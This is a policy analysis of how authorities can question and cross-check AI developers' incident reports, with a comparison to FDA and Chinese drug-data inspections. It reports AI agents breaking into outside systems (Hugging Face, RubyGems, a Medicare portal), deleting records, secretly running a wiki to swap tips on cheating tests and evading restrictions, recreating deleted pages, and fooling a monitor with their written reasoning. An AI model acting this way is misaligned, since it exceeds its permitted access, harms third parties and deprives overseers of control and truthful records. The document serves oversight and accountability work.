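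The choice of trigger greatly affects how many notices the authority receives. Suppose a developer's monitoring raises 1,000 alerts a month, of which 20 are real incidents. If every alert required a notice, only one notice in 50 would concern a real incident. If staff had three days to check first and could dismiss 90% of the false alarms, the authority would receive 118 notices, about one in six of them real. Three more weeks of checking might remove most of the remaining 98 false alarms, but the 20 victims would stay exposed during that time. A short checking period therefore provides most of the benefit. The EU Code further reduces the number of notices by letting companies combine several similar incidents in one report.

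Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is a good reason to delay publication but a weak reason to delay telling the victim privately, because the victim usually has to know about a flaw before it can fix it. The slow track in OpenAI's framework promises an initial public notice "as soon as possible", and a developer could reasonably hold that notice back until the victim has repaired its system. Services Australia wanted the same protection, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement.

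The securities rule carries more of this risk because its notices are public from the start, so it allows a delay if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. An AI reporting law can avoid most of the risk by keeping the first notice confidential and setting a later date for publication. The authority must then protect the notices, because attackers would want to steal records of unpatched flaws in government systems.

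## Questioning a report: requests for information

A developer's first notice is usually short, even when it arrives on time, and the developer decides what goes into it, so an authority that wants more has to ask. The EU's AI Office has had formal powers to question developers since 2 August 2026, and it began using them within weeks. The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is located, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An American developer that sells in Europe therefore can't refuse to answer on the grounds that it is based outside the EU.

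### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a model's provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article sets no standard deadline, so the AI Office chooses one each time. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel gives good reasons.

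Lawyers may answer for a company, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write. The main limit on the AI Office's questions is that each must help it assess compliance. An official should therefore name the duty each question relates to, because a company may object that it relates to none.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act adopted in July 2026, left Article 91 unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026). But it gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. The Office can send a simple request for information about these systems or adopt a formal decision that requires an answer.

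| | Simple request about a system | Formal decision about a system | Article 91 request about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faults in an answer for which the request must warn of fines | Incorrect or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |

A simple request is a poor way to count incidents because the company need not answer. The rules are also less clear on whether a company can be fined for leaving some incidents out of its answer. The warning in a simple request covers only incorrect or misleading information, but the Omnibus's article on penalties also allows fines for incomplete replies and makes no exception for simple requests.

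Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions, but the AI Office titled its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, though the title might lead a company to think it could decline. A Sidley Austin lawyer quoted by The Next Web said that refusal can itself bring a fine.

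### When answers are insufficient

If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, which the Omnibus also left unchanged. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code and weights, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can question a company or evaluate its model before opening formal proceedings. It can also reopen a closed case that relied on incomplete or misleading information, so a misleading answer remains a risk for the company after the case closes.

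An evaluation is of limited use in checking an incident report. Testers can see what a model does today, but not how often its agents left their test environment last spring or when staff first noticed. That information is in the company's records and its employees' memories, so the AI Office has to ask for it.

### The requests of 2026

Before August, the AI Office relied on informal talks, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues". According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic would send more information about their incidents, but left open whether to follow up formally.

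Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August, and Mätzler dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because MLex had published *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* by 26 August.

The AI Office sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq. In one, it asked developers of the most advanced models about independent external evaluation, the monitoring of models already on the market, and security against physical, human and AI-related threats. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. The AI Office asked them for those summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright rules.

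The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This gives companies a reason to talk early, but what they say in an informal meeting is not a reply to a request that warns of fines. An official who relies on an important statement from such a meeting should ask the company to confirm it in reply to a formal request.

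In October the press named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient before sending its requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified the Euronews report. The report probably concerns the August requests, since they cover the same subjects. But Punto Informatico writes that the AI Office acted on the scientific panel's advice, which might mean that it sent new requests after the panel's special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission had called that meeting to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

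On Friday 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO, it also asked which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies' incident reports and the press had not given the Commission an overall picture. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August requests at the time.

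The question about the number of incidents came 74 days after the first formal requests. Judging by the Commission's public statements, the August questions dealt mainly with how companies secure models, use outside evaluators and monitor products. A company can answer such questions with long descriptions of its procedures, which take officials weeks to read and may not reveal a single failure. An authority that has just received an incident notice should first ask for the total number of incidents. The answer also helps it judge the descriptions of procedures, since a company with forty escapes has to explain why its controls did not stop them.

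### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The Act's wording supports the lawyers who doubt that it covers models still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If an experimental model, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal, is not a general-purpose model under this definition, its developer has no duty to report its incidents, and Article 91 may not cover questions about it.

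The Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico takes the opposite view. The official accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that the Hugging Face attack went beyond testing because it affected the EU market. This reading fits the purpose of the law, since the exemption exists to protect research and an attack on another company's servers is hard to describe as research. The law's wording is a problem for this reading, though, because the definition depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and the attack did not involve selling the model. According to Punto Informatico, the Commission's broad reading could trigger its first legal clashes with the companies.

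The Commission's position is much stronger if the model was already on sale when it was tested. The exclusion covers models only "before" they reach the market, so a developer that tests a released model can hardly rely on it. The November question about which models were involved is therefore more important than it looks. The AI Office could also tie its questions to released models by asking about test incidents as evidence of how well the developer contains and monitors the models it sells. The developer might reply that an unreleased model's escape is weak evidence about a different product, and a court could agree.

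Even if the Commission is right, the Act may not cover some incidents, such as a break-in at an Australian agency that has no effect on the EU market.

When the scope of a request is unclear, a developer can omit incidents without admitting it. Suppose the AI Office asks a company to list all serious incidents involving its general-purpose AI models. The company knows of twelve, but ten happened in tests of unreleased models, so it lists only the other two. The official who reads the answer does not know about the ten omitted incidents. The company's lawyers read the Act in a way that makes the answer complete, and the Commission would have to win the argument about scope before it could fine the company for the omissions.

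Careful drafting can prevent much of this. The official should describe the events in ordinary words, such as "any connection to a computer outside the company", instead of a legal term whose meaning is disputed. The request should also ask how many events the company has left out because it believes the Act does not cover them. The company may refuse to describe those events, but the official will know it is withholding something and can challenge the refusal.

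### Drafting questions that are hard to answer misleadingly

A typical vague question might be, "Please describe any incidents in which your AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and the measures you have taken." The developer in the invented example at the start could answer it by resending its first letter, and would not have to mention the six weeks of earlier connections or the five escapes by another route.

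A better version would be longer:

> This request covers every run between 1 January and 31 October 2026 in which one of your AI models could use tools, including runs for training, testing and internal work. An "outside contact" is any attempt by a model to connect to a computer that your company does not control and had not approved for that run. Include attempts that failed or did no harm. (1) How many runs were there? How many did you search for outside contacts, and how did you choose them? (2) Which logs did you search, and by what method? When you tried the method on known outside contacts, what share did it find? (3) How many outside contacts did you find? For each, name the model, the date it went on sale in the EU (if it has) and the owner and country of the outside computer. Give the dates of the first contact and the first automated alert, and the dates when an employee first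 knew and when you told the owner. (4) For each outside contact, attach the original logs and the first internal message about it, without edits. (5) Which runs, periods and systems did you not examine? Which records no longer exist? How many outside contacts have you left out of this answer, and why? If you do not know an answer, write "not known" and explain why.

The total number of runs lets the official estimate how many escapes the company has not found. In the invented case, staff checked 2,000 of the 90,000 runs and found five escapes. If they chose the 2,000 at random and caught every escape in them, the best estimate for the whole test is 225 escapes, with a plausible range of about 70 to 530. If they had found none in a random 2,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 135 escapes in the whole test.

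These estimates depend on how the company searched. The letter described the 2,000 runs as "comparable" to the one that set off the alert, so they were not a random sample, and the rate in the other 88,000 could be higher or lower. The search may also miss cases. If the company tested it on 20 known escapes and found only 12, the official should assume that it misses about 40% and raise the estimate from 225 to 375. Anthropic's figure of more than 140,000 reviewed runs would be more informative if it came with the result of a similar test.

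Asking for several dates prevents a company from giving only the most flattering one. The invented developer counted its 40 minutes from the alert on 14 May, but the answer to question 3 would also include the first contact on 2 April. The date when an employee first knew would then show how long the company knew but said nothing.

Original records are harder to slant than a summary because the staff who wrote them were usually trying to solve a problem, not satisfy a regulator. For example, an engineer's message that "this has been going on since April" would contradict a letter that mentions only May. Officials should at first request such records only for the events the company found, since no authority could read all the data that OpenAI is reviewing.

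Question 5 matters most when the company has searched very little. A developer that prefers not to look for incidents can normally say that it has no evidence of any. To answer question 5, it would have to write that it did not examine 88,000 runs and kept no logs of outgoing traffic before 10 May. If it instead claimed to have examined everything, it would be making a specific claim that a single internal document could disprove, and staff could report such a document through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

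When questions are precise, a company may answer only what the official asked. For example, if an agent uploaded confidential files to a website the company had approved, the upload would not count as an outside contact under the definition above. The request can therefore end with a broader question, such as whether the company knows of any other fact that would change a reader's view of the incidents. That question is vague, but a company that answers "no" will find it harder to defend an omission later.

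A developer may ask for an extension for the whole request because one part is difficult, so it is better to set separate deadlines. The developer can give the counts and dates it already has within about a week, while tests of its search method and copies of the logs might reasonably take a month.

An authority without the AI Office's powers can send the same questions as a voluntary request, preferably to several developers at once so that it can compare their answers. If three of them report how many runs they searched and a fourth describes its safety culture instead, the official has reason to question the fourth further.

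## Checking a report against data the developer does not control

Even the best answers to an authority's questions come from the developer's own files, so an official should compare them with records that someone else keeps. The table lists the main outside sources.

| Source | Claims it can test | Independence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of affected organisations | When an agent got in, and what it read, copied or changed | High, though a victim may play down its losses | Whose agent it was; other victims |
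| Journalists and outside researchers | Whether the developer left out an incident with public traces | High, though some rely on unnamed staff | The model's reasoning; private systems |
| Whistleblowers | What the company knew, and when | Depends on the person's motives | Anything outside that person's work |
| Estimates of computing power and electricity | Whether the developer runs more than it declares | High | What the computers were doing |
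| Cloud and chip suppliers' records | Which customer used a machine, and when; how many chips a company bought | Moderate, since the developer is a big customer | Whether an action was authorised |
| Filings to other authorities | Whether the developer's accounts agree | Low, since the developer wrote them all | Facts missing from every filing |

### What affected organisations can see

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. An authority could therefore check OpenAI's account against one that Hugging Face wrote before it knew who was responsible.

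Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the logs. It thought the agents might be running on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but they were OpenAI's own test agents, which fitted neither description. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed to submit, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers. An authority that expects to examine such logs should have an open-weight model ready to run on its own computers, or it may have to rely on the developer it is investigating.

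Many victims do not notice an intrusion, so a victim's silence is poor evidence that nothing happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two affected organisations the company had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Services Australia seems to have missed the Medicare intrusion too. The victim's logs can still help once a notice supplies a date and a network address to search for.

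One of Anthropic's incidents shows how such a search could find details missing from a developer's report. In its July report, the company said that its model Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from a company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report did not mention the deletion, which the victim could probably have found by comparing the database with a backup.

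Third parties also keep useful records. Another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic says the package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, and an official could compare both figures with PyPI's logs.

### Incidents that outsiders found first

In late August, researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents when they found DseWiki, the German site that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The agents had been using it since May to swap tips on cheating in tests and getting round OpenAI's restrictions. La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*, which carries Reuters' investigation, describes how the researchers traced the activity. About half of the agents had names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".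 Server logs linked much of the traffic to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly.

A name alone would prove little, because anyone can sign a message "OpenAIResearcher". The combined evidence was much stronger, and an official could check the public parts without trusting the researchers. But the researchers could not see why the agents acted as they did. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, they had only what the agents wrote on the wiki, and they said the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) would probably reveal much more.

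On 4 September, Reuters cited insiders who said OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and said its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand" (The Business Times, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki*, 2026). It did not say when it had learned of the activity (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, 2026).

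OpenAI said the wiki activity was not a security incident, according to NDTV. That explanation has some merit, because the wiki accepts edits from the public and the agents did not have to break in to write on it. But when a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents created backup pages. The researchers also found attempts to manipulate the site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called attempted hacking. OpenAI disputes this. OpenAI's other reason for not reporting the activity was that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. This is a bigger problem for an authority, which cannot tell how often a behaviour happens if a company reports only one example of each kind.

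In the RubyGems case, the victim had noticed the attack but did not know who was behind it. RubyGems' security team announced on 12 May that it was dealing with a major attack and had paused new sign-ups (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). Four months later, Nightingale tied the attack to OpenAI. Hundreds of the malicious packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the agents had opened 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, using the same retrieval methods (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*). OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the platform. Nightingale understood from people in the RubyGems community that the company had never told them.

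Willison's two possible explanations are that OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or that it knew about the attack and chose not to contact RubyGems. The public evidence does not show which is right.

Clues had been public for months. A malware database entry from 7 July, OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), lists malicious code in a RubyGems package called "oaicx2721076". It does not name OpenAI, and the package may not have belonged to the May campaign. An authority does not need to solve such cases itself, because it could send every developer a list of recent unexplained attacks and ask each one whether its agents were responsible. A false "no" would then be a specific statement that later evidence could disprove.

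### Computing power, electricity and suppliers' records

Outside estimates of computing power are better suited to checking how much a company trains than how its agents behave. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the power that data centres draw and checking whether the declared uses account for the total. They say this poses unsolved technical problems and that satellite images are only a less robust supplement. Their methods concern thousands of chips running for months, whereas an agent that breaks into a website may use a tiny fraction of one data centre.

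Even a large computing project can be too small to detect from outside. OpenAI says that its review of old agent activity uses about 7,000 dedicated AI chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. That is about $3 per chip per hour, a plausible rental price, so the two figures are consistent. But the chips might draw 10 to 15 megawatts, which would be hard to pick out at a site that uses several hundred. A power reading also would not show whether OpenAI was using the chips to search for incidents or to train its next model.

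Suppliers can provide more precise information. In the wiki case, outsiders could trace traffic to Azure, but Microsoft is probably the only company besides OpenAI that could identify the customer that rented the machines. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI and owes its customers confidentiality, so a foreign authority may need a court order or the developer's consent to get this information. The authority should at least ask the supplier to preserve the records, since many companies delete logs after a few months. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud supplier to ask, but chip makers' sales records would still put a rough ceiling on the developer's capacity.

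Testing contractors are also suppliers, but their records are of little use as a second source if nobody reads them. All of Anthropic's known break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside firm, which Anthropic named in July as Irregular. Neither company had noticed that the test machines could reach the internet.

### What the developer has told other authorities

A developer's filings with other authorities also come from the developer, so their agreement with its report proves little. Gaps in what it tells them can be more revealing. According to Nolan, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. A foreign official who learns of such a refusal can ask the developer the same question.

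Anthropic's correspondence with Congress gave readers a clearer reason to treat its count of three incidents as a minimum. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the company had not fully answered whether it could affirm that there were no others. Anthropic disclosed a fourth the following week.

### Developers' searches of their own logs

A developer can see far more than any outsider, and Anthropic's search was quick. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and found the three incidents the next day among 141,006 test runs. It wrote to the affected organisations on 27 July and published three days later.

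But it had missed some runs that also had internet access. The company found these in August while assembling files for METR, the evaluation organisation, and they contained the fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

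Finding all four known cases is a useful but small test, since a method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The wording also does not rule out milder incidents. An AI reviewer may also miss certain kinds of incident. When Anthropic tested another of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. An official should ask whether the reviewer in a search relied on the model's explanations or checked its actions separately.

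These limits also apply to Dave Orr's testimony, reported by Information Age, that Anthropic had looked for intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. His statement deserves more weight than a bare denial because it followed a very large search, but it does not cover Australian companies. Agencies could test it by asking Anthropic for the network addresses its test machines use and searching their own logs for those addresses.

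A developer's interpretation of incidents is harder to check than its counts of them. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure in the models, and stressed that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. After further experiments, the company withdrew the first judgement and said the stop might have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but few outsiders could have made it because the company had not released the transcripts in July.

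### Estimating how many incidents are on neither list

An official who has a developer's list of incidents and an outside list can estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next.

Suppose that a developer reports 40 incidents. Outside sources list 15, of which 10 are also on the developer's list. The developer has therefore reported two-thirds of the incidents that others found. If it has reported two-thirds of all incidents, the total is 60:

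40 × 15 / 10 = 60

The two lists together contain 45 different incidents (40 + 15 − 10), so about 15 of the estimated 60 are on neither. With only 10 matches, random error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 45 to 75.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, a conspicuous incident, such as one that shuts down a website, is more likely to be on both. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which 20 incidents are conspicuous and 110 are not.

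| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| On the developer's list | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| On the outside list | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| On both | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Estimate | 20 | 110 | 60 |

The formula gives the right answer for each group separately, but less than half the true total when the official combines the groups. Nine of the ten matches are conspicuous incidents, which the developer reports far more reliably than quiet ones, so its reporting looks more complete than it is. Splitting the lists by type helps if there are enough matches. Here the quiet group has only one match, and a second would cut the group's estimate from 110 to 55. An official should normally treat the combined figure as a minimum.

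Copying between the lists causes the same error. If a developer reported only what outsiders had already exposed, all 15 outside incidents would match and the formula would give zero missing incidents. The official should therefore use the developer's list as it stood before the outsiders published, so OpenAI's later confirmation of the RubyGems attack would not count as a match. An outside list can also copy from the developer's. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, dates the break-ins between April and July and omits the January one, which Anthropic had not yet disclosed.

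Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If the official recognised only 8 of the 10 incidents on both lists, perhaps because one list gave the date of the event and the other the date of discovery, the estimate would rise from 60 to 75.

The public cases of 2026 are too few for a useful calculation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents, but it has not published a list of them. An authority could ask for that list in confidence and compare it with reports from national cybersecurity agencies.

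### Whistleblowers across borders

Outside records can reveal an incident, but usually only staff can say when the company learned of it. In the wiki case, four people told Reuters that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate agents' activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. An authority needs records to settle such a dispute. It can ask the insider which message or meeting would prove the claim, then demand the record of it from the company.

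Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but not certain to work, because much depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. One encouraging precedent is the case of the drugmaker Ranbaxy, where a former employee helped expose falsified records.

The EU's AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the Office can send them further questions without learning who they are. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive bans retaliation, and employers can't use a contract to remove its protection. Staff are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary.

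An engineer in Dublin can rely on these rules in an Irish court, but one in San Francisco who uses the same tool would probably have to fight a dismissal in an American court, where the directive has no direct force. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or particular colleagues, but it does not list foreign governments. Similarly, a federal law on trade secrets shields people who disclose a secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law, but it does not mention foreign officials.

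An American employee who sends internal files to Brussels takes a greater legal risk than one who sends them to California's attorney general. A foreign authority can reduce that risk by suggesting that the employee see a lawyer first. It can also ask the employee for only a document's name and date, then request the document from the company, though sharing even those details may breach a strict confidentiality agreement.

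Confidentiality agreements can keep people quiet even when a court would not enforce them. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees could have lost shares for criticising the company. An authority can ask a developer to tell its staff in writing that no agreement stops them from speaking to that authority. Anthropic accepted something similar in its agreement with METR, which allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. A developer that refuses to let its employees share such information with a government should have to explain why.

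### Models used only inside the company

A model that works only on a developer's own systems has no customers to complain and may have no victim outside the company. OpenAI's wiki agents swapped tips on a public site, where strangers eventually found them. But the agents in the Hugging Face case used OpenAI's file-sharing service, according to Nolan, so outsiders could not see their messages. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledges in its report that an internal team saw the unauthorised communication in late May but that nobody escalated it. The first sign visible outside the company was the attack on Hugging Face in July.

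Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its permitted environment. He says the company did not answer. Almost no data from outside Anthropic could answer his question. Electricity use might show that a developer runs more computers than its customers need, but the extra computers could be used for training, testing or internal work. The two-list method also fails, because there is no outside list to compare with the developer's.

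The developer's own logs may also become less informative. Nolan reports that OpenAI found the chain of thought of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than the chains of thought of earlier models. A company that searches such logs honestly could therefore still miss an incident.

The remaining source is the company's staff. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing employees and looking for inconsistencies, but warn that some may lie without being detected. An authority could ask to speak separately to several engineers who run the internal models, and ask each of them the same narrow questions about the last time an agent did something it was not supposed to do. If one describes an incident that the company's report leaves out, the authority can ask the company about a specific date and system. If they all give the same prepared answer, the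 authority still has not checked the company's claim.

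## Inspecting drug plants abroad: what regulators learned about falsified records

An authority that doubts a company's answers can send staff to inspect the original records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this at foreign drug plants for decades, and its work in India and China is the best documented case of a regulator that depends on records firms keep outside its territory. In March 2021, 73% of the plants registered to make active ingredients for the American market were overseas, as were 52% of those making finished drugs, according to *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

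The FDA cannot test every pill, so it relies on a plant's records to show that staff made and tested each batch properly. It therefore requires data integrity, meaning that records must be complete, original, accurate and unaltered.

### What falsified records look like

One way to falsify records is to repeat a test until it gives a passing result, then report only that result. Suppose that a bad batch has a 30% chance of passing any single test because measurements vary. A laboratory that tests it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can file as the official result. In June 2015, FDA inspectors at Zhejiang Medicine, a Chinese maker of drug ingredients, found that staff tested samples before the analysis they reported. According to RAPS's *A Peek Behind the Curtain*, some of these trial results seemed to show unknown substances that could have put batches outside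 the permitted limits.

Staff can also delete bad results. In March 2015, inspectors at Zhejiang Hisun, another Chinese company, found that someone had deleted test results from computer hard drives and thrown away chromatograms, the graphs used to identify what a sample contains. Someone had also switched off the audit trail, the software log of who changed what and when, according to FDAnews' *OMQ's End-of-Year Review Finds Many Issues With Overseas cGMP Practices*.

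China's own inspectors found similar fraud in clinical trials. *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016), published by the country's drug inspection centre, CFDI, lists some of the clumsier cases. One employee had signed temperature records from January 2008 but only started work at the hospital that August. A laboratory reported finishing its tests by July 2010 on a machine whose factory certificate was dated March 2011. In some trials meant to show that a new product matched an established one, the laboratory had compared the new product with itself.

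Inspectors caught these cases by checking a record against another the forger had forgotten, such as a staff file or a delivery certificate. In other trials, the audit trail showed more tests than the study reported. Forgers have to make every record agree, which gets harder with more records.

Brennan (2015), in *FDA Form 483s From India*, reviewed 50 FDA inspection reports and found that most observations concerned fairly ordinary problems with paperwork or procedure, though in one case staff altered official documents in front of an inspector. BioPharma Dive counted 11 companies that received FDA warning letters in 2015 about manufacturing at Indian plants. At least nine plants lacked proper controls against the manipulation of electronic data. The lack of such controls does not prove that anyone cheated, but it leaves a plant unable to show that its data was not manipulated.

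### The Ranbaxy case

On 13 May 2013, Ranbaxy USA, the American subsidiary of India's largest drug company, pleaded guilty to felony charges over adulterated drugs from two Indian plants. It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Business Standard reported that three of the seven counts concerned making the drugs and four concerned false statements. The company also admitted failing to file required reports with the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013).

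Much of what Ranbaxy admitted was omission and delay. It acknowledged that its testing records were incomplete and that it had not told the FDA about drugs that broke down too quickly. It kept distributing an acne drug for 13 months after the drug failed a stability test, which checks whether a medicine lasts as long as it should. It also waited several months to recall a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, according to a law firm's summary, *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*.

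The case seems to have begun with Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive who sued the company, accusing it of knowingly giving the FDA false information. He said he had alerted the authorities after the company failed to correct problems it knew about, and one of his lawyers called him the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions. Thakur received about $49 million of the settlement, according to Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013).

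The Ranbaxy case took a long time to resolve. The civil settlement covered claims to government health programmes between April 2003 and September 2010. The FDA banned about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs in 2008, reached a settlement with the company in 2011 and obtained a consent decree, a court-backed agreement, in 2012. The guilty plea came in 2013, five years after the ban and ten years after the earliest claims. The FDA could therefore protect patients from some of the drugs long before prosecutors could prove a crime.

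Records were still being falsified at the company after the plea. In January 2014, eight months later, FDA inspectors found workers backdating forms at a Ranbaxy plant in northern India, probably the one at Toansa, in Punjab. Michigan Public (2019) reports that the FDA barred Toansa's drugs from the American market after a 2014 inspection found violations in quality testing.

### China's order to check trial data

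On 22 July 2015, China's drug regulator issued Announcement No. 117 (2015), which required companies with pending applications to check their own clinical trial data. They had until 25 August to submit a report and a pledge of truthfulness signed by the company's legal representative, or to withdraw their applications. If inspectors later found that the data were not authentic, the regulator would accept no applications from the company for three years. It would also blacklist companies and individuals that had falsified data.

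The regulator could refuse a drug application without proving fraud if the data were incomplete, if nobody could trace them to their source, or if they looked doubtful and the company had no reasonable explanation. A company therefore could not benefit from having lost the records that would have exposed it.

| | Applications | Share of those that had to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| On the regulator's list | 1,622 | |
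| Exempt because they needed no clinical trial | 193 | |
| Had to be checked | 1,429 | 100% |
| Withdrawn by late August 2015 | 317 | 22% |
| Withdrawn by the end of June 2016 | 1,193 | 83% |
| Inspected by the end of June 2016 | 68 | 5% |
| Refused by the end of June 2016 | 30 | 2% |

The June 2016 total for withdrawals comes from an official's remarks in The Pharma Letter's *China FDA official views new drug clinical trial data verification* (2016), and the other figures are CFDI's. The often-quoted share of 83% is correct if the 193 exempt applications are excluded. With them included, it would be 74%.

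The timing of the withdrawals is more revealing than the total. In August, companies filed self-examination reports for 1,094 applications, which the order required them to support with signed pledges. They withdrew roughly four in five of these applications after vouching for the data.

The penalties had been the same since July, but inspectors went out for the first time in October. On 10 November the regulator published what inspectors would look for, and the next day it refused 11 applications from eight companies. Between 26 November and 20 January it announced 805 withdrawals. Under the rule for predicting concealment, the fine was unchanged but the chance of discovery had risen sharply. Officials may also have pressed companies privately, which would not show up in these figures.

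From March 2016 the inspection centre named the drugs it was about to inspect and gave companies ten working days to withdraw. On the first three lists, companies withdrew 12 of 37 drugs, all of which had survived the earlier rounds. In a later round, according to CFDI's *CFDA issues the Announcement of the Registration Application of Self-examination and Inspection* (2017), the regulator offered not to pursue companies that withdrew before an inspection, though it would publish their names. Kaplow and Shavell recommended similar leniency for offenders who report themselves before they are caught.

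The withdrawals do not measure how many companies lied, because a company could also withdraw to fill gaps in its files and apply again. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2022), the regulator called for checks on 2,033 applications in the first two years, and companies withdrew 1,316. Inspectors visited the trials behind 313 applications and suspected falsified data in 38, or 12%. The rate among all the original applications was probably higher, because companies that had falsified data had good reason to withdraw before an inspection.

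China was acting mainly as a home regulator. Only 146 of the 1,094 applications with reports were for imported products, and the regulator could disqualify Chinese hospitals that falsified trials. A foreign authority that sent AI developers a similar order might not get a similar response. It could still copy China's sequence by requiring a signed statement, allowing a short period for corrections without punishment, and then promptly carrying out a few inspections and publishing the results.

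### Notice, translators and staff

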